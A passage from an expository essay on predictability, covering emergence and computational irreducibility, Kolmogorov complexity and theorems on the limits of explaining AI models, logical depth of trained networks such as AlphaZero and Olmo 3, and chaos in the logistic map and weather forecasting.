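Premise 3 is easier to defend. Even the best physical predictions contain measurement error, rounding error and simplifying assumptions. The formula for the pendulum is a model of successful prediction, although it drifts by most of a swing within an hour. Forecasters therefore grade predictions on a scale. One common measure is the Brier score:

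B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect record to 2 for a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, so success is a matter of degree. Suppose it rains for ten days and two forecasters each get the same six days right. The one who is 60 percent sure every day scores 0.48. The one who is 90 percent sure scores 0.66, which is worse because that forecaster was overconfident.

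The conclusion in statement 4 follows, but it is modest. An irreducible system may still be predictable by ordinary standards, though the argument gives no method for predicting any particular one.

### A dilemma for theories of emergence

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly targets a family of theories about *emergence*, the appearance in a whole system of features that look new and unpredictable even to people who understand its parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau holds that a feature is weakly emergent if people can derive it only by simulation. He uses irreducibility to argue that the need for simulation is a fact about the system, not just a gap in our knowledge.

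Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that Bedau's account of emergence has a problem whichever standard of prediction he chooses. If predictions must be perfectly accurate and complete, every physical system is emergent, because nobody can predict any of them that well, and the label no longer separates a living cell from a pendulum. If predictions only have to meet the ordinary standard, which allows some error, irreducibility can't guarantee that prediction will fail, and what counts as emergent depends on how much error an observer accepts.

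Philippe Huneman's version also requires an emergent system to show stable regularities at a larger scale. It still depends on irreducibility to make the smaller scale unpredictable, so it faces the same choice. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure them by how much computation a derivation needs. But Hovda acknowledged that this amount varies with the formal language and with how one counts steps, so it is partly a matter of convention.

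A defender could apply the exact standard only to mathematical systems, such as cellular automata, where the exact state of a row of cells is well defined. Rule 90 has a known shortcut to that state and rule 30 doesn't, so the standard separates the two. Tabatabaei Ghomi allows for a purely theoretical difference like this, but he thinks it can't account for the differences people observe in nature. That seems right for rivers and living cells, whose exact states nobody can measure. It is less convincing for computer programs, where people often want the exact output and must run the program unless they have a shortcut.

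### When merging works

A question with a short answer can still depend on every detail. Because rule 110 is universal, someone could in principle choose a starting row that makes it carry out a long calculation and show the yes-or-no result as the color of one cell. Describing the final row only as "yes" or "no" is about as coarse as a description can get. But changing one cell of the starting row may change the calculation, so one can't group similar starting rows together and still expect the right answer. Similarly, changing any one cell in a row barely affects the share of black cells but always changes whether their number is odd or even.

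Gas pressure, by contrast, can be predicted without tracking individual molecules. According to *Prediction*, an office room contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet to a good approximation the air obeys pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. Pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of impacts on the walls, so swapping two molecules or changing the directions of a few makes almost no difference to it.

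*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses the gas law to argue that irreducibility merely reflects our failure to find the right variables. The example doesn't support so strong a claim, because the gas law doesn't give the position of a particular molecule, and a person who needs that position still has no shortcut.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, discussed a similar case in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, though no cell moves. Dennett argued that such patterns are nonetheless real, because a person who tracks them can describe and predict the grid with much less information than a record of every cell would require.

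On an otherwise empty grid, a glider moves a million cells along each axis in four million steps, which can be predicted without simulating any of the steps. The prediction holds only while the path is clear. If the glider hits something, what remains can depend on exactly where and when they met, so knowing that a glider is approaching is no longer enough to predict the result.

How real such patterns are also depends on the observer's interests. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several valid mergings for the same automaton. They concluded that the system determines which mergings are possible, and people choose among them according to what they want to know.

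Coarse-graining therefore helps answer a question only if the discarded details do not change the answer by more than an acceptable error. The coarse rule must also be easier to work with than the original. The 12-cell merging of rule 110 meets the first condition for many questions, but nobody knows of a large shortcut for the resulting automaton.

Finding a suitable coarser description may itself require simulation. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) hypothesizes that some statistical properties of the Game of Life are easy to observe in simulations but impossible to predict from the rules without them. Even if so, someone who has measured such a property in a few runs can use the result to predict it in similar runs without simulating them.

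Before calling a system irreducible, it helps to name the question and the tolerated error, and then check whether any known method answers that question within that error with much less work than simulation. As far as anyone knows, such a method exists for the rough share of black cells in rule 30's center column but not for the exact color of a distant cell. The claim that rule 30 is irreducible is therefore incomplete without a stated question.

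## Incompressibility and the theorems about explaining AI models

Premise 2 is that an explanation must be shorter than a simulation, and "shorter" can refer to text length as well as computing time. Two recent papers use an exact mathematical measure of how short a description can be to prove limits on explaining AI models. These theorems do not depend on whether any system is computationally irreducible.

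### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, usually counted in bits. The object can be anything a computer can store, such as a text, an image or a network's weights. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole record.

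Programs differ in length from one language to another, but Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov showed independently in the 1960s that this hardly matters for large objects. Suppose the shortest Python program that prints a certain file is 10 billion bits long. Attaching that program to a Python interpreter written in C gives a C program that prints the same file. Measured in C, the file's complexity is therefore at most 10 billion bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every file. A 10-million-bit interpreter adds at most 0.1 percent. For a 50-bit string, though, the result can depend almost entirely on the language, so the measure is of little use for short strings.

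No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. A second program could run it on strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would consist of the first plus a few extra lines, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

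Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but failing to compress it proves very little. Ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the digits of π, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. Likewise, the size of the smallest file anyone has made of a language model is only an upper limit on the model's complexity.

### Counting the short programs

A string is *incompressible* if it has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all strings are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

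There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Shortening one by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most 9 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 of those. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened that much. The same bound holds for any length n, since there are 2ⁿ strings and only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that are short enough. Fewer than one string in 10³⁰ can be shortened by more than 100 bits.

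A long description doesn't imply a long computation. The record of a million coin tosses is incompressible, but anyone can find the 700,000th toss by looking it up. Rule 30's pattern has a short program, but there is no known way to find its later rows without simulating it. A run of rule 30 that starts from a million random colors also has no known shortcut, and its description must include all those colors.

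Evidence that a neural network is irreducible would therefore not show that its shortest description is long.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as an understandable function g that approximates f. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The *Complexity Gap Theorem* states that if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a fixed constant, then f and g differ on at least one input.

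The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

K(f) depends on what the model does, not on the size of its file. A network with a billion weights that does nothing except add two numbers correctly has a very low K(f), because a short program can do the same job.

The theorem also leaves open how often f and g disagree. A model might decide on loans by a one-line rule, except that it approves one 1,000-bit application, picked at random by its designer, that the rule would reject. This model's complexity is at least about 1,000 bits, because someone with its program could recover those bits by searching for the exception. The one-line rule is far simpler, so it must be wrong somewhere, but it is wrong for only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applications. The rule is an excellent explanation for an ordinary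 applicant but a bad one for a security inspector, because the designer could use the exception to get a loan approved at any time.

If the behavior has no pattern, a short explanation must be wrong often. Rao considers a random function, in which a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer to each n-bit input. He claims that an explanation will get at least a quarter of the answers wrong if it is even slightly more than n bits shorter than the full table of answers. This is false as stated. With 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million one-bit entries. Storing 60 percent of them and answering "no" to everything else takes only about 630,000 bits and gives the wrong answer for about 20 percent of inputs. The counting argument does support the one-quarter error bound for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length.

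Even the corrected result has little bearing on useful models. Knowing some of a random function's outputs does not help predict the others, so a model that does well on inputs it was not trained on must be computing a more regular function.

Rao concludes that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The proof relies on a lower limit on the error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. Rao assumes that this limit becomes significant as models grow more complex, but it depends only on which outputs are possible. The limit is zero for outputs such as probabilities, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. So Rao has proven the conclusion only if "negligible" means no error on any input.

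For complex models, Rao recommends explanations that cover only the neighborhood of one case. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 640, and the score never changes by more than 2 points per $1,000 of income if nothing else changes. Then "the score is about 640" is correct to within 10 points for any income within $5,000 of the applicant's, and the applicant can see that a small raise won't help much. Rao's definition only requires an understandable function that approximates the model, so this counts as an explanation even though it gives no reason for the score.

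### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that also takes the model's performance into account. They call it a quadrilemma, because it says that these four conditions can't all hold:

- The model works in a complex environment, where the correct outputs are hard to describe even for someone who has the inputs.
- The model performs well.
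- The explanation is short enough for people to understand.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any accuracy, the probability that the model gives to each possible output.

For an input x and a correct output y, the inequality is:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The first term, often called the *surprise*, is 0 when the model is certain of y and rises by 1 each time Q(y|x) halves. |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of the model's behavior on x, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, input or output. Averaging over the environment gives the general result.

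In words, the model's surprise at the correct output plus the length of the explanation can't be much less than the complexity of the correct output. The proof turns the explanation into part of a program:

1. Given e, a program can calculate the probability of every possible output for x.
2. It can use these probabilities to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
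3. The explanation followed by this codeword is therefore enough to print y. The program also needs a few bits to mark where the explanation ends, which is why the inequality has a logarithm of L|e|.
4. No program that prints y from x can be shorter than C(y|x).

As an invented example, take a question whose correct answer has a complexity of 5,000 bits, and an explanation in plain English characters at 7 bits each. Ignoring the constant, these are the minimum lengths:

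| Probability the model gives to the correct answer | Surprise in bits | Minimum length of a completely faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 4,000 | 140 characters |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 2,000 | 425 characters |
| 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 500 | 640 characters |
| 1 | 0 | 710 characters |

(These probabilities are less hopeless than they look, because the probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of all its words.)

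The theorem requires longer explanations for better models, but for a single question it never requires one much longer than the answer itself, which here is about a paragraph, even if the model is perfect. This is because a program can always print an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of the answer.

The requirement is much stricter for a model as a whole, because a long list of questions can count as a single input. A model might store the phone numbers of 500,000 people, each made of seven random digits, or about 23 bits. A completely faithful explanation of one answer needs only one number, but such an explanation of the whole model has to include all of them, which takes about 11.6 million bits.

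### What the extra length contains

A telephone directory is incompressible, but each entry is clear. People can understand it without memorizing it once they know that it lists names alphabetically with a number beside each. A model that looks up numbers in such a table is just as easy to understand, even though a completely faithful explanation of it is more than a million characters long.

Suzuki and Wang claim that a very long text is never understandable, but not that a short one always is. Their evidence is about human limits. At 238 words per minute, a person who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so even a small model with a billion 16-bit weights would take four years. Under their definition, the weights and code of such a model are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use them. They also note that if a long text is easy because it is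 repetitive, a short program can replace it. This reply works for a million repetitions of "01" but not for the directory, which has no repetition to remove.

Their own extreme case, which resembles the directory, is an environment whose only correct output is a fixed random string. A model that always prints this string performs perfectly, and its explanation has to be about as long as the string, even though the only thing to understand is that the model has stored it. In the opposite case, a model has to produce random coin tosses. Every sequence is equally good, so the model's surprise accounts for all the complexity, and a one-line explanation is enough.

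Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a mechanism adds only the length of its program, however long that program takes to run. (*Logical depth*, the subject of the next section, measures this time.) A completely faithful explanation is long because it includes content that no short program can generate, such as names, dates and the irregular verbs of many languages. Stored facts like these may account for much of the length of a language model's description. How much is an empirical question, since a network could also contain thousands of small, unrelated mechanisms that are as hard to summarize as a list of facts.

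Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model that matter for its use. They want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, and they leave nearly faithful ones to future work.

Another of their results suggests that giving up a little performance can sometimes allow a much shorter explanation. They start with a simple probability distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that is enormously complex. Any exact description of the new distribution has to identify the complex output, so it is very long. A model that follows the original distribution performs almost as well and has a short, completely faithful explanation.

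### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* presents its conclusion as stronger than Rao's trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. It argues as follows:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a large language model. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe its behavior on every input.
2. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, the main type of AI program in the 1980s. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules.
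3. History shows that expert systems are weaker than large language models.
4. Therefore no such rules can cover everything a language model does, and the capabilities they miss are the valuable ones.

The term "expert system" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it includes every possible set of readable rules, even those nobody has written. The history in step 3 concerns only systems that people built, so it can't show that no better set of rules exists.

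The paper tries to fill this gap by explaining why expert systems failed. It argues that a skill involves many quantities that continuously affect one another, while language and logic consist of separate symbols. Its example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best knife angle depends on the gap between the bones and the force of the cut, which in turn depend on the angle. But a short equation describes a pendulum, whose angle and speed also affect each other continuously. A language model also runs on digital computers, which store each number with a limited number of digits, so its weights and code are already a complete set of discrete rules. There are too many of these rules for anyone to read, and the argument doesn't settle whether a readable set exists.

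Even if no set of readable rules covers everything a model does, the behavior left out may not be the valuable part. Alphabetizing a list is useful, and one sentence describes it completely. A model's odd response to a misspelled word may be very hard to explain and have no practical value.

The paper also rejects the idea of using a larger AI system to explain a smaller one, because someone would then have to explain the larger system. This is only a problem if people can't use an explanation without understanding whatever produced it. They can instead test the explanation's predictions on new inputs, as a computer can check a proof in Lean no matter who wrote it.

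### Finding a small circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, it may be hard to find. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a neural network by the computations inside it, often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's units that still produces some behavior when they switch off the rest. (A unit is one of the sums in a layer, together with the simple function that follows it.) A network of 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10⁹⁰, so nobody can try them all.

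Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this search in simple layered networks. They proved that many versions of it are NP-hard, like finding the shortest route through a set of towns, and that many remain hard even if certain kinds of approximate answer are allowed.

A small construction shows how such difficulty can arise. When a and b are each 0 or 1, one unit can compute "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1), and the weights of the next layer can turn a into "not a" by computing 1 − a. A network can therefore evaluate any formula in logic, outputting 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If no combination of inputs makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and an empty circuit reproduces it exactly. No known method can check this for every formula without the work growing enormously as the number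 of inputs rises. "This network always outputs 0" could therefore be a complete and faithful explanation that nobody can confirm.

These results concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less demanding versions of the search are feasible. For a single input, for instance, a researcher can switch off units one at a time and leave each one off if the output stays the same. In a network of 300 units, this takes at most about 45,000 runs, even if the researcher starts again after every success. It leaves a circuit in which every unit is necessary, although a much smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

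## Logical depth and the short recipe behind a trained network

*Logical depth* measures the running time that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, suggested the idea in the 1970s and published a full account in 1988. He wanted to distinguish objects that contain evidence of a long history, such as a human body, from trivial ones, such as a perfect crystal or a random sequence.

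### Bennett's definition

Bennett rejected defining an object's depth as the running time of the shortest program that produces it, because that definition is unstable. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) quote the passage in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* Suppose the shortest program that prints a certain file has 1,000 bits and runs for a million years, while a program of 1,003 bits prints the same file in a second. Under that definition, the file would be a million years deep. But translating both programs into another language could easily make the fast one shorter, and the same file would then be only a second deep.

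Bennett therefore allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest. An object's depth at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that produces it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. With s = 20, the file has a depth of one second in either language.

The allowance also measures the strength of the evidence for a long history. Coin tosses are about a million times (2²⁰) less likely to spell out a particular program than one 20 bits shorter. Someone who thinks an object came from a fast program with 20 unnecessary bits therefore assumes a one-in-a-million coincidence. Bennett used this reasoning in his final definition, which he restated in the blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d can itself be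 compressed by at least s bits.

### Four objects compared

| Object | Short description | Time to produce it from that description | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | One line of code | About as long as printing it | Shallow |
| A record of a million coin tosses | None shorter than the record | About as long as printing it | Shallow |
| The first million digits of π | A short program | Somewhat longer than printing it, by known methods | Unproven, at most slight |
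| A list of which of the first million programs halt | A short program and about 20 bits | Astronomically long | Very deep |

The zeros and the coin tosses are at opposite ends of the Kolmogorov complexity scale, yet both are shallow. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett claims only that the digits of π may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a small, fast program that prints them. Known methods also compute π in time that grows only a little faster than the number of digits, so π can't be very deep.

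Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of a list recording which programs halt. No program can produce such lists for every length without extra information, but the first million entries can be computed from one number, the count of those programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to write down. A computer can run all million programs side by side until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop, so the list is complete. This takes as long as the slowest program that halts, and as the lists get longer, that time outgrows every computable function.

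Rule 30 has a short program and no known shortcut for computing a distant row, so such a row may also be deep, though far less deep than the halting list.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. Suppose x is shallow and a short, fast program turns x into y. Then a fast program for x followed by the conversion is a fast program for y. This combined program has little more redundancy than the program for x, because the conversion adds only a few bits, so y is shallow too. A process that tosses coins might produce a deep object quickly, but only with low probability.

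Copying a deep object can be quick because the original already has the depth. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile nutrient solution won't turn into a bacterial culture overnight unless someone adds a bacterium. One is enough, because that first cell already contains nearly all of the culture's depth. Similarly, an engineer can copy a network's weights in minutes, but if the weights are deep, a long computation must have taken place earlier.

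### AlphaZero: a short recipe and a long computation

Training is a computation, so its inputs determine its result. This gives a bound on the complexity of a network's weights:

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seeds + c

Here c is a small constant. A *seed* is a short number from which software generates all the "random" choices in training, such as the initial weights. Without seeds, truly random initial weights could add billions of bits. Bennett similarly argues that if a pseudorandom generator had produced all the chance events in the earth's history, living things would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth.

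AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear case of a short recipe because it needed almost no outside data. Its designers supplied a learning program and the rules of a board game. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Starting from random weights, the program played against itself, using the network to guide 800 simulated continuations before each move. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network's outputs better matched the search's move probabilities and the results of the games.

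Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, reported training AlphaZero on 44 million self-play games of chess over about nine hours and 140 million of Go over 13 days. They generated the games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and trained the network on 16 second-generation ones. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play the chess games and nearly 180 years for the Go games. In a thousand games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

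The chess network has more than 20 million weights, or over 600 million bits at 32 bits each. If the rules and the code take up a megabyte, the recipe is about 8 million bits long, little more than 1 percent of that. (The bound assumes a run in a fixed order. When thousands of chips work at once, small differences in timing change which games arrive first, and an exact copy would need a record of them.)

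Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it makes a computer run a long computation that eventually ends. Such an object contains no evidence that the computation has been done, and it may be shallow. AlphaZero's code is ambitious. Bennett calls an object *wise* if it is deep and makes many other deep objects quick to produce. The trained weights may be wise, because they make strong moves quick to find in a vast number of positions.

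### A language model: a recipe longer than its result

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 along with its training data and code. The institute trained the 32-billion-weight version on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 10²⁴ operations.

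At roughly four characters per token, the training text fills about 22 terabytes, while the weights, at 16 bits each, fill 64 gigabytes. The recipe is therefore more than 300 times longer than the file it produces, and would still be more than 30 times longer if the text were compressed tenfold. The recipe's length is a valid upper bound on the complexity of the weights, but it is useless here because the length of the weights file is a much lower one.

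The huge training run also doesn't show that the weights are logically deep. Under Bennett's definition, a short training recipe would be evidence of a long history, but this recipe is hundreds of times longer than a program that simply prints the weights. If the weights are close to incompressible, they are shallow no matter how long training took.

The recipe is short only if it doesn't have to include the training text. Bennett allows for this with a relative version of depth, where y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. Olmo 3 may be deep relative to its training text, since the rest of the recipe is a modest amount of code. The text also has a long history of its own, because people wrote it. Under the slow growth law, AlphaZero's weights can get their depth only from the training run, but a language model may get some of its depth from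 the text.

### How much of the training time counts

Nobody can compute the depth of a given network, because no program can compute depth in general. The training time gives only a probable upper limit. If a short recipe and a random seed produce the weights in time t, the slow growth law makes a depth much greater than t unlikely. Showing that the depth is close to t would require proving that no equally simple process produces the weights faster.

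People do find faster processes. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu reported a fiftyfold reduction in computation over comparable self-play methods. His program KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and surpassed a program that had used thousands of them for two weeks. KataGo's weights differ from AlphaZero's, so the result doesn't bound the depth of AlphaZero's weights. It does suggest that the ability to play Go at a given level is shallower than it appeared from the early training runs. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) calls the depth of an ability *acquisition depth*, meaning the depth of the task of obtaining any system with the required capability, whatever its weights.

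Much of the remaining training time may go into details that depend on the random seed. Two runs with different seeds usually give very different weights but similar performance. Some of the differences have no effect. In a simple layered network, for example, one can reorder the 256 units of a layer in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways without changing any output.

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's rounded weights at different stages of training. The estimates fall as the network learns and rise when it overfits, fitting accidents of its training examples. Most of the information is in the leading digits of the weights, which supports the idea that learned structure takes up only part of the weight file. But the estimates are not the true complexity.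 For example, such a method treats the initial weights as random, although a seed of a few dozen bits may have generated them all.

Few papers apply logical depth to neural networks. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) conjectured that everyday data have great logical depth that parallel processing can't reduce, and that networks with more layers can compute deeper functions at the same Kolmogorov complexity. These remain conjectures. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) and *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) replaced Bennett's measure with a computable one, which counts the layers of inference between a fact and a stored set of premises. Under certain assumptions, the two measures agree up to a constant factor. But a trained network doesn't come with a list of premises, so the new measure doesn't yet give the depth of its weights.

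### Whether the recipe is an explanation

Even if a trained network's behavior is too complicated to summarize, people may still be able to explain the process that produced it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) defend this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They explain such a network by its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), objective, learning rule and data. The first three fit into a few equations that students can learn in a course, but the data do not, and nobody could grasp the whole dataset by hearing every image and label read aloud.

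They argue that a person with the recipe can modify it and build networks for new problems, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task they perform. They also doubt that a compact account of the trained network exists. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. Much of what people know about the world is also arbitrary, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song.

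No amount of computing will reveal the color of the balloons in a song, so a network that can state it must have stored it. Everything about good play in Go follows from the rules, and AlphaZero's short recipe generates a great deal of it. Go strategy needs a long description only if there is too little time to compute it. Sunehag notes that producing an output with less computation than its depth can take a much longer description. The balloon fact therefore has no short account because it is incompressible, while the obstacle for Go is logical depth.

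The main objection to treating the recipe as an explanation is that it accounts for how a strong network came to exist but gives little help in predicting what that network will do next. Lillicrap and Kording concede that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network chooses one Go move over another. To get AlphaZero's evaluation of a new position from the recipe alone, someone would have to repeat the training, which would take nearly 180 chip-years, and then run the network. Someone with the weights, which are much longer than the recipe, would only have to run the network, which takes a fraction of a second.

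The short recipe is more useful for explaining how the network came to be as it is. Researchers can change the objective or remove some of the data, train again and compare the results, though each comparison requires another training run. They can also reason from the objective without retraining, for instance by expecting a chess network not to give away its queen for nothing.

The recipe may not be the most compact account either. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that process images, asks whether a description of vision must always include all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. Only certain sets of weights perform well, and they may share properties that people could describe without the pictures. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open the possibility that someone will find a language that describes trained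 networks compactly.

Sunehag proposes a test that doesn't depend on length. A proof, or an explanation of one, improves people's understanding when it gives them reusable ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. A training recipe passes this test for engineers who want to build a similar network. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output for the Navier–Stokes proof, but on this test that figure is irrelevant to the proof's value for mathematicians. Sunehag points instead to early follow-up work, including a paper that explains part of the construction more accessibly.

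## Chaos

Chaos makes a system hard to predict when its starting state is known only approximately, because tiny differences in that state grow exponentially. This property is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Irreducibility and logical depth are separate obstacles, which concern the work of computing a result from a starting state known exactly.

### The logistic map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a form of the *logistic map*, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. These two runs start 0.001 apart:

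| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.289 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 0.971 | 0.113 | 0.402 |
| Second run | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.919 | 0.298 | 0.837 | 0.546 | 0.992 | 0.033 | 0.129 |

After eight steps the gap is 0.273. Doubling 0.001 eight times gives 0.256, so the gap has roughly doubled at each step, though unevenly.

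The *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures this growth:

λ = lim (1/n) Σ ln |f′(xᵢ)|, as n grows without limit

Here f is the rule, and the sum runs over the first n values of x. The slope f′(x), which is 4 − 8x for this map, is the factor by which one step stretches a tiny difference. The factor is close to 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and close to zero when x is near one half. For nearly every starting value, the average of the logarithms is ln 2, or about 0.693, so a small difference d grows to about d × 2ⁿ after n steps. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos, provided the values stay within a fixed range. (Two savings accounts that earn the same interest also drift apart exponentially, but they aren't chaotic, because the balances just keep growing.)

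An error of 10⁻¹⁵ in the starting value doubles at each step and fills the whole range after about 50 steps, since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Ordinary computer numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so by step 60 rounding alone makes a simulated value useless as a guide to the true one.

### A formula for a chaotic system

This map nevertheless has a shortcut. If x is written as sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ). Each step just doubles the angle, so:

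xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

For x₀ = 0.2 the starting angle is 0.4636476 radians. Multiplying it by 2⁸ gives 118.694, and the squared sine of that is 0.402, as in the table.

The formula also shows why predicting many steps ahead requires a very precise starting angle. If the angle is written in binary as a fraction of a half-turn, each doubling moves the binary point one place to the right. Whole half-turns don't change the squared sine, so after n steps the result depends only on the digits after the first n. Finding x₁₀₀₀ to three decimal places therefore requires about 1,010 binary digits of the starting angle, and each further step requires one more.

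If the starting value is exactly 0.2, we can compute the required 1,010 binary digits and use the formula once, which takes far less work than simulating a thousand steps with about a thousand digits each. If the starting value comes from a measurement, no instrument can supply that many digits, so neither the formula nor a simulation can predict the value after a thousand steps. Rule 30's starting row, by contrast, is known exactly, but nobody has a fast way to compute a distant row.

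### The limit on weather forecasts

The *butterfly effect* is named after a 1972 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. According to RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (2008), the paper's title asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that two states of the atmosphere may become as different as two randomly chosen states within a limited time, however small the initial difference between them. Better measurements could not extend forecasts beyond that limit. If errors instead doubled at a fixed rate, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. With a doubling time of one day, for example, a thousandfold improvement in the starting data would add ten days.

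A simplified calculation shows how better measurements can extend a weather forecast by only a limited time. Errors in small motions, such as those inside a cloud, grow quickly and then disturb larger motions. Suppose an error takes 7 days to spread to the largest weather patterns from patterns half their size, 3.5 days to reach those half-size patterns from ones half as big, and so on. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., never exceeds 14 days. Measuring ever smaller motions would extend the forecast by days at first, then hours, then minutes.

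Lorenz tested the idea with a simple model of two-dimensional flow. In the model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. The result holds only if small motions have enough energy. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

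Errors in large-scale patterns limit today's weather forecasts more than the butterfly effect does. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when errors in the starting data fall to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggested that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of regional weather.

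### Weather models that learn from data

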